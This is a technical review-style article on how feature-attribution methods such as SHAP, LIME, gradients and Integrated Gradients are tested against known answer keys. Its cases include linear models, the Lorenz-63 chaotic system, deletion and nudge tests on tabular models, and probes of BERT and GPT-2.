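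Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass this check for linear regression and fail it for the two classifiers. They suggest that a linear surrogate may be a poor fit for predicted probabilities, or that the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries. Neither explanation works for logistic regression in their set-up, because they gave the explainers the log odds, which for that model are a linear function of the inputs, like the output of linear regression.

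On datasets with only numerical features, LIME did almost as well on logistic regression as on linear regression, but its performance on logistic regression collapsed where some features were categories, such as a person's occupation. The researchers turned each category into a column that is 1 for people who belong to it and 0 for everyone else.

The key and SHAP use different reference points for these columns. Suppose 30 per cent of people have a certain occupation, and its column has a weight of 2. For someone with a different occupation, the key is 2 × 0 = 0, while the exact SHAP value is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6. Numerical features do not have this problem because the researchers had rescaled them to have a mean of zero, so the SHAP formula reduces to wⱼxⱼ.

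This mismatch should lower SHAP's scores, but it is unlikely to explain averages near zero. In a separate experiment with synthetic data, converting numerical features into categories only slightly reduced the accuracy of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression.

The scores for permutation importance suggest that the software also affected the results. In a linear model, replacing feature j with values from the data changes the output by wⱼ(E Xⱼ − xⱼ) on average, which is the SHAP value with its sign reversed. Since the comparison ignores signs, the two methods should have received the same scores when they used the same background. Yet on linear regression they averaged 0.677 and 0.920, and on one dataset with three features they scored −0.105 and 0.845. The definitions cannot explain gaps this large, so the averages are weak evidence about how exact versions of the methods compare.

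The key also depends on where each feature's zero point is. Min-max scaling moved the zero points and hardly changed the accuracy of the logistic regressions, but LIME's average correlation with the key fell from 0.258 to 0.165 and SHAP's rose from 0.212 to 0.239. For naive Bayes, the key is a feature's whole log-odds term. SHAP subtracts the term's average, so even an exact SHAP calculation would not match this key.

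### Both kinds of key in the Lorenz system

Linear models give the slope and the contribution a simple relationship. In an August 2026 preprint, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared both with known answers in a nonlinear system whose variables interact. They used Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection that became a standard example of chaos:

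dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The state (x, y, z) traces a path with two lobes, shaped like the wings of a butterfly. It circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. Between the lobes, a small change in the state can determine which lobe comes next.

The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast all three variables 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. It reached an R² of 0.9999 on test data. They then applied seven methods: the gradient, gradient times input, three versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They did not test LIME. With three inputs and three outputs, each method produces nine numbers per state.

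Three references were derived from the equations without using the network. All three start from the tangent-linear model, which describes how a very small change in the starting state grows over time. It therefore gives the true slope of every forecast variable with respect to every input.

| Reference | Calculation | Question | Methods it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | True slope | What would a very small change in the input do? | Gradient |
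| State-weighted | True slope times the input's value | What does the input contribute relative to zero? | Gradient times input, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation |
| Path-integrated | Average true slope on the straight line from the baseline, times the distance | What does the input contribute relative to a chosen state? | Integrated Gradients, SHAP |

The researchers mapped each input's importance by adding the absolute values of its attributions over the three outputs. The gradient totals were low in the lobes and peaked between them, with y largest, x second and z much smaller. Integrated Gradients, with the average state as its baseline, assigned little importance to any variable near the centre. Higgs and colleagues report that SHAP with the same baseline gave similar results, with y the most important variable overall.

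The equations show why the methods disagree at the centre. Take the state x = 0, y = 0, z = 15. Integrating the tangent-linear model over 0.25 time units gives these true slopes:

| Forecast variable | Slope in x | Slope in y | Slope in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0 |
| y | 4.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Raising y by 0.1 therefore changes the forecast of y by about 0.56. But the long-run averages of x and y are both zero by symmetry, so x and y are at their baseline values in this state. SHAP and Integrated Gradients must therefore give x and y zero attribution for every output. Both methods attribute the whole difference from the baseline forecast to z, the variable with the smallest slopes. The applicant's exactly average credit score gets zero attribution for the same reason.

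When the researchers changed SHAP's background, filling in missing variables from real states within a fixed distance of the one they were explaining, its map looked much more like the gradient's, with high values for x and y between the lobes. They interpret this version as measuring the effects of small, realistic departures from the current state. Only the pattern of total importance is similar, however, because the values themselves shrink towards zero with the neighbourhood, as they do in Neighbourhood SHAP.

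The numerical comparison used 500 states, which gave 4,500 numbers per method. Magnitude correlation compares the absolute values of the attributions with those of the reference. Sign agreement is the share of entries with the correct sign, excluding the quarter with the smallest reference values.

| Measure | Against the matching reference | Against a mismatched reference |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |
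| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |

The first range excludes one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the α1β0 rule, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. In the climate benchmark, the same rule had marked regions as raising the response when they lowered it.

Random guessing would get half the signs right, so agreement of 0.65 to 0.76 is only modest. Higgs and colleagues attribute this agreement to the equations, which they say fix the sign of each slope for all three references. This cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying a slope by a negative value or distance reverses its sign. Their signed correlations between the gradient and the state-weighted group were close to zero, from −0.08 to 0.02.

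They also measured whether each method picked the most influential input and ranked all three correctly. With only three inputs, a random guess picks the most influential one a third of the time, so these measures distinguish the methods less sharply than magnitude does.

### Errors in the network and errors in the explanation

The Lorenz references describe the physical system, but the methods explain the network, so a method can describe the network correctly and still disagree with the references if the network learned the wrong slopes. Apart from rounding, this is the only possible source of error for the gradient, because the software computes the network's slopes exactly.

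SHAP may also disagree with the path-integrated reference because that reference uses the formula for Integrated Gradients, which can differ from SHAP when variables interact. The exact SHAP values of the physical system would have been easy to compute as a reference, because three variables and one baseline give only eight combinations of current and baseline values, each needing one run of the Lorenz equations.

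The attribution errors were largest where the network forecast best. At states where small changes grew more unevenly across directions, six of the seven methods agreed better with the matching reference, with rank correlations between error and unevenness of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast errors rose slightly with unevenness, with a correlation of 0.23.

Their explanation is that small errors do not grow quickly inside the lobes, so a network can forecast well there with the wrong slopes. Forecasting is harder between the lobes, but the network had learned the main direction in which changes grow. The measure of agreement may also contribute to this pattern. It compares the directions of two sets of numbers, and when one direction dominates, getting that direction right is enough for a high score.

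Such errors in the network's slopes would mislead someone studying convection, but the network's gradient would still correctly show how its forecast would respond to a small change in input.

Weather models allow a less exact version of the same test, because meteorologists already compute gradients from physical models to see how forecasts depend on starting conditions. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. For cyclone Xynthia, an AI model's gradients highlighted the same narrow band of moisture as a physical model's. For GraphCast, another AI weather model, the gradients were numerically exact but overestimated sensitivity to moisture by a factor of ten and showed effects in physically implausible places.

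### The circularity objection

A key made of slopes favours gradients, and a key made of contributions favours SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The results follow this pattern closely.

| Study | Key | Gradient | Contribution methods | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamalakis and colleagues | Contributions | About 0 | Integrated Gradients about 0.8 | Not tested |
| Potyka and colleagues, logistic regression | Slopes | 1.00 | SHAP −0.07 to 0.27 | 0.98–1.00 |
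| Rahnama and colleagues, linear regression | Contributions | Not tested | SHAP 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Higgs and colleagues, magnitude only | One per family | High only with slopes | High only with contributions | Not tested |

The objection is strongest against the claim that such a test can identify the best attribution method overall. Potyka and colleagues require a faithful score s to satisfy

f(x + h) = f(x) + h·s + e(h),

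where h is the change in the input and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h does. They prove that only the gradient meets this requirement, but this is the standard definition of the gradient. They accept that whether scores should represent the slope is a philosophical question.

In OpenXAI, a benchmark that uses the weights of logistic regression as its answer key, SmoothGrad matched the key better than LIME and SHAP did. Rahnama and colleagues criticise this key because the weights are the same for every input and so cannot capture what is particular to one prediction. But a linear model's slopes are the same for every input, so a key that varied between inputs would misstate them.

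A contribution key can assign zero to a feature that would change the prediction if switched on, as one of their own examples shows. They train a logistic regression on two yes-or-no features and obtain a weight of 0.422 for each. At the input (1, 0), their key gives the first feature 0.422 and the second feature zero. But switching the second feature on would raise the log odds by 0.422, which a user hoping to increase the prediction would want to know.

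The two keys in this example correspond to different experiments on the model. Switching the second feature from 0 to 1 shows its weight, and resetting the first from 1 to 0 shows its contribution. Neither experiment depends on LIME, SHAP or the gradient, so a user can choose a key without circular reasoning by deciding which change she is interested in before she sees how any method performs.

Once the question is specified, comparing a method's output with the known effects can still expose mistakes. SHAP and permutation importance should have given the same answer on linear regression, so their different scores point to a problem in the calculations. The comparison can also measure how much accuracy a user loses by substituting one quantity for another, as the mismatched scores in the Lorenz study do.

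The size of that loss depends on the data. In the climate maps, temperatures are above the baseline as often as below it, which drives the correlation between slopes and contributions towards zero. If every feature in a linear model were one unit above its baseline, each feature's contribution would equal its slope and the correlation would be 1. A score near zero in one benchmark therefore doesn't predict how badly SHAP would rank slopes in another.

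A user may also want to know the effect of a particular change to an input, which slopes and contributions do not generally provide. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that applies the logistic function to x². At x = −0.5 the predicted probability is about 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign is right for both changes. A suitable answer key would give the effect of the change the user is considering. The climate benchmark comes closest, because in an additive function a contribution also gives the effect of resetting one temperature to its average. However, its key does not give the effect of warming the same point by half a degree, and none of the four studies scored the methods against a chosen step like this in a nonlinear model.

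## Tests on networks and other models trained on real data

The correct attributions for a network trained on loan records or photographs are unknown, so researchers test attribution methods by changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the attributions predicted the change in output. Which method looks best depends heavily on how they change the input.

### Nudging one feature and deleting several

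A nudge test moves one feature slightly from its current value and holds the others fixed. The correct answer is the resulting change in the output, which is close to the slope times the distance if the move is small enough. A deletion test replaces the features that a method ranks highest with neutral values, such as their averages, and measures how much the output changes. The method scores well if the change is large.

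The two tests can favour different methods even when the model is linear. Suppose a credit model lowers the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in credit score and by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in income. An applicant's credit score is 0.1 standard deviations above average, and her income is 2 standard deviations above average.

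| Percentage points of risk | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, per standard deviation | −5 | −2 |
| SHAP value | −0.5 | −4 |
| Effect of raising the feature by 0.1 standard deviations | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Effect of replacing the feature with its average | +0.5 | +4 |

The gradient, which ranks credit score first, does better on the nudge test. SHAP, which ranks income first, does better on the deletion test because the deletion effects in the last row are the SHAP values with their signs reversed.

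The replacement value also matters. If the tester replaces a feature with random values from the data, and both features are normally distributed, the average size of the change is about 4 points for each. The applicant's credit score is close to average, but most of its random replacements are not.

Deleting several features together can reveal joint effects that a small change to one feature would not, as in the earlier saturated model, where either of two features is enough to keep the output high. But many deletion tests measure only the size of the change in output, so they cannot show whether an attribution has the right sign.

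### Direction and response in retrained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran nudge tests on five tabular and three image datasets. The tabular data covered the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds. The networks were small ReLU networks for the tabular data and convolutional networks for the images. Average test accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80 to 100 per cent.

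They then picked 20 test examples per dataset and examined every non-categorical feature, except in the image data, where each pixel is a feature and they sampled ten. To establish the ground truth for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and spread the feature's value evenly over a neighbourhood extending 10 per cent of its range on either side. A feature that runs from −3 to 3 standard deviations could therefore move by up to 0.6 standard deviations, far enough for curvature and kinks to matter. Neighbourhoods of 1 to 50 per cent gave similar results.

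The copies supply the answers to two questions:

- **Direction:** is the average output higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down? The user says yes if the attribution exceeds a threshold.
- **Response:** does the output vary more across the copies than it does in 80 per cent of comparison cases, taken from 100 other examples? The user says yes if the absolute value of the attribution exceeds a threshold.

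The response question is a stricter proxy for whether the output responds at all, because a feature with a moderate effect counts as a "no".

Each threshold gives a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, the share of "no" cases in which the user says yes. Lowering the threshold raises both. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A perfect method's curve passes through the top left corner, where the user says yes in every "yes" case and in none of the "no" cases. Random guessing gives the diagonal. Every combination of dataset, method and question has ten curves, one per network.

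The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay near the diagonal, which represents random guessing, in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Gaussian LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks, but in many cases they did no better. On images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a slope to remain accurate across the neighbourhood.

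SHAP fails on the direction question partly because of the threshold rule used to read its values. As in the credit-score example, the sign of a SHAP value depends partly on whether the feature is above or below its average, and the rule does not correct for this. If features are above their averages as often as below, even exact SHAP values for a linear model would put the curve on the diagonal.

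The same reasoning explains why Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which is each feature's average after rescaling, than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. With the minimum as baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is never negative, so in a linear model the attribution has the same sign as the weight. Even so, the results for both baselines were often near the diagonal.

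The direction results are thus good evidence against interpreting a large positive SHAP value as a reason to raise the feature, but weaker evidence that no other interpretation would work. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the threshold rule because fairness researchers have interpreted attributions in a similar way in published work. The response question avoids the problem with signs. In a linear model, the absolute SHAP value grows with the size of the weight, so it should tend to be larger for features with strong effects. The threshold rule is therefore a less likely explanation for poor results on the response question.

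LIME may also have been at a disadvantage. It used 100 Gaussian samples with a variance of 0.1, the same noise as SmoothGrad, and a ridge penalty of 1. The formula Bilodeau and colleagues give for it has no intercept, so the coefficients depend on the level of the output as well as its slope. For a model that always returns 1, this formula gives a single feature at x = 1 a coefficient of 0.48, although the slope is zero.

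Twenty examples are enough to show large differences between methods but not small ones, so a slightly informative method could easily look like guessing. With ten features, each network's curve is based on about 200 answers. If half of the correct answers are yes and the cases are independent, a true-positive rate near one half has a standard error of 0.05. On the response question, where roughly a fifth of the answers are yes, the standard error is about 0.08. The real uncertainty is larger because features of the same example are not independent. All ten networks share the same 20 examples, so the spread between their curves reflects retraining, not the choice of examples.

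### Ranking features by their response to a nudge

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) nudged inputs to test SHAP and LIME on models that predict Californian house prices and red wine quality. Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as expected, which is useful when nobody knows the right output. They trained 85 models of six types on each dataset and kept those with an error within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 boosted-tree models for house prices and 27 tree ensembles, some of them boosted, for wine. Such models have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient was not a candidate attribution method.

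They added the same amount to each standardised feature in turn and compared the model's responses with the attributions.

| Result | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between size of attribution and size of response | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature did not move the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
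| Model pairs with the same top feature but opposite responses to it | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Features with near-zero attributions whose nudge still changed the prediction or explanation noticeably | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Cases where the ratio of the top two attributions did not match the ratio of responses | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The 14 per cent for wine is the share of model pairs with the same top feature in which nudging that feature raised one prediction and lowered the other. SHAP gave the same top feature for 88 per cent of all pairs, and LIME did so for every pair. Spieker and colleagues conclude that neither method fully captures the direction of change. However, the comparison ignores the sign of the top feature's attribution, so both explanations could be correct while the models respond in opposite ways. The 14 per cent is therefore not an error rate, but it does show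 that agreement on the most important feature does not determine which way a prediction will move.

The rank correlations are a better test of the attributions, and they are well above the zero expected from random attributions. They compare only sizes, so they are consistent with SHAP's poor results on direction. The size of a linear model's weight affects both the response to a nudge and the absolute SHAP value. A feature's distance from its average affects only the SHAP value, which weakens the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. These distances also explain why the ratios in the last row match so poorly. If two features have equal weights, the model responds equally to a nudge in either one, but one can have ten times the SHAP value of the other if it lies ten times as far from its average.

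Differences between explanations did not reliably reflect differences between models. When SHAP ranked different features highest for two models, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not the case in 76 per cent of such pairs for house prices and 66 per cent for wine. LIME almost always ranked the same feature highest for the wine models. Spieker and colleagues do not determine whether that feature really dominated all 27 models or LIME made different models look alike.

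### Deleting the top features of a freight model

SHAP looks much better in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026). The researchers trained models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by land and sea, using 5,964 records and 47 features. They tested six types of model: logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and boosted trees. They ranked the features with SHAP and with Gaussian LIME, replaced the top five with their training averages, and compared the effect with replacing five random features.

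| Five features deleted | Average change in predicted probability (percentage points) | Predictions that changed class |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 | 17.8% |
| Random five | 4.7 | 5.2% |

Of the 47 features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, mostly for the destination country. Their averages, such as one-eighth for Nigeria, are values that no shipment can have. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with random values from the training data instead of averages. This keeps every indicator at 0 or 1, although it can still mark one shipment as bound for two countries. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random deletion.

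These results are consistent with the nudge tests, because a model can depend on a feature without responding to a small change in it. The three models used earlier to illustrate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues share a SHAP value of 1 but have different slopes. Deleting the feature by replacing it with random background values lowers the output by 1 on average in all three, which confirms the SHAP value but does not measure the slope.

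The freight test is also less demanding than the nudge tests, because it averages the size of the change over many shipments and ignores its direction. Random deletion is an easy baseline to beat. Each shipment has one destination, so the other 37 country indicators are already zero, and replacing a rare country's indicator with its average barely alters the input. SHAP and LIME clearly find features that the models use, but Balfaqih and Arief did not test a ranking by gradient, so it is unknown whether one would find those features equally well.

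A shipment in Balfaqih and Arief's data shows the difference between a contribution and a slope in real models. It carried 7,301 units of rapid test kits to Nigeria, and all six models predicted with near certainty that it went by air. For most of the models, SHAP gave the quantity a positive value and LIME a negative coefficient. They explain that SHAP compares the quantity with a background, while LIME's coefficient measures the local slope. Both signs would be right if, for example, larger quantities make air transport less likely and 7,301 is below the background average. Balfaqih and Arief warn that a practitioner who reads the two side by side could draw opposite conclusions.

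### Conflicting explanations in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered explanations to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but did not expect the attribution values to match. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

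Krishna and colleagues measured how often six methods agree: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for more than one defendant.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between the two pairs was consistently weaker. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so these differences are disagreements only if the user wants both pairs to measure the same thing.

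Some conflicts have other causes. On news articles, SHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.11 with the other methods, compared with 0.27 for LIME, although both work by removing words. On photographs, where LIME and SHAP switched the same image patches on and off, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Choices such as what counts as a feature can therefore matter as much as the quantity a method is meant to measure.

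In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When one was from SHAP, participants picked it about two-thirds of the time. Common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date, a better match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who encountered such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them.

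### Recent comparisons that include gradients

In *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026), the choice of attribution method made almost no difference on two tabular datasets, one on census income and one on credit-card defaults. The paper used the remove-and-retrain test, which averages each method's attributions into one ranking of the features. The test then replaces up to half of the features with their mean values, starting with the highest ranked, and trains a new network each time. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, so a lower score means a better ranking.

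| Method | Income | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient times input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| Katakam's own gradient-based method | 0.401 | 0.379 |

Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The scores also allow a less favourable reading, because the deletions lowered accuracy only slightly under any ranking. The share of features removed runs from 0 to 0.5, so dividing a score by 0.5 gives the average accuracy along the curve. For income this is 79 to 80 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent before any deletion. A retrained network can make up for a missing feature with others that carry similar information, so the scores are weak evidence about the original network, as in the earlier retraining test on images.

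Deletion tests on language models show clearer differences between the methods. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, report a score for how much the prediction changes when the words a method ranks highest are deleted. For the language model BERT on film reviews, LIME scored 0.68, SHAP 0.61, Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input 0.54 and the plain gradient 0.36. LIME and SHAP have an advantage here because both calculate their attributions by removing words, whereas a gradient describes the effect of slightly changing a word's numerical representation. Manna and Sett criticise such tests because a sentence with missing words can be unlike anything the model saw in training.

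How a test deletes words can also decide the outcome. Some tests delete each word with a probability that depends on its attribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method with larger average scores then keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. *ICE* (2026) compared gradients with attention weights, another source of word scores, on seven language models in six languages. The results for both depended on the operation used to alter the text.

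In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of GPT-2, a small language model, into many separate features. They trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then ran a nudge test, increasing the activation of one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recording how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table compares these changes with two scores for 116 features.

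| Score | Rank correlation with size of effect | Rank correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight, which is the slope of the probe's logit | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP value for the probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The correlations of 0.10 and −0.05 were not statistically significant. The slope predicted the direction of the effect and SHAP did not, as the linear formula would suggest. The SHAP scores are averages over 2,000 reviews. For a linear probe, the signed average is the weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same data, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance in sampling.

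SHAP's advantage on size probably has to do with how Xie and Al-Moubayed scaled the nudges, which were larger for features with larger typical activations. SHAP values also grow with a feature's typical spread, while the weight alone does not.

They repeated the test with a small neural network as the probe. SHAP and Integrated Gradients again tracked the size of the effects, both with correlations of 0.28, but none of the methods tested, which did not include the plain signed gradient, tracked their direction. The attributions also agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Some of that gap may arise because the attributions explain the probe, while the measured effects describe GPT-2. The Lorenz-63 study had a similar mismatch.
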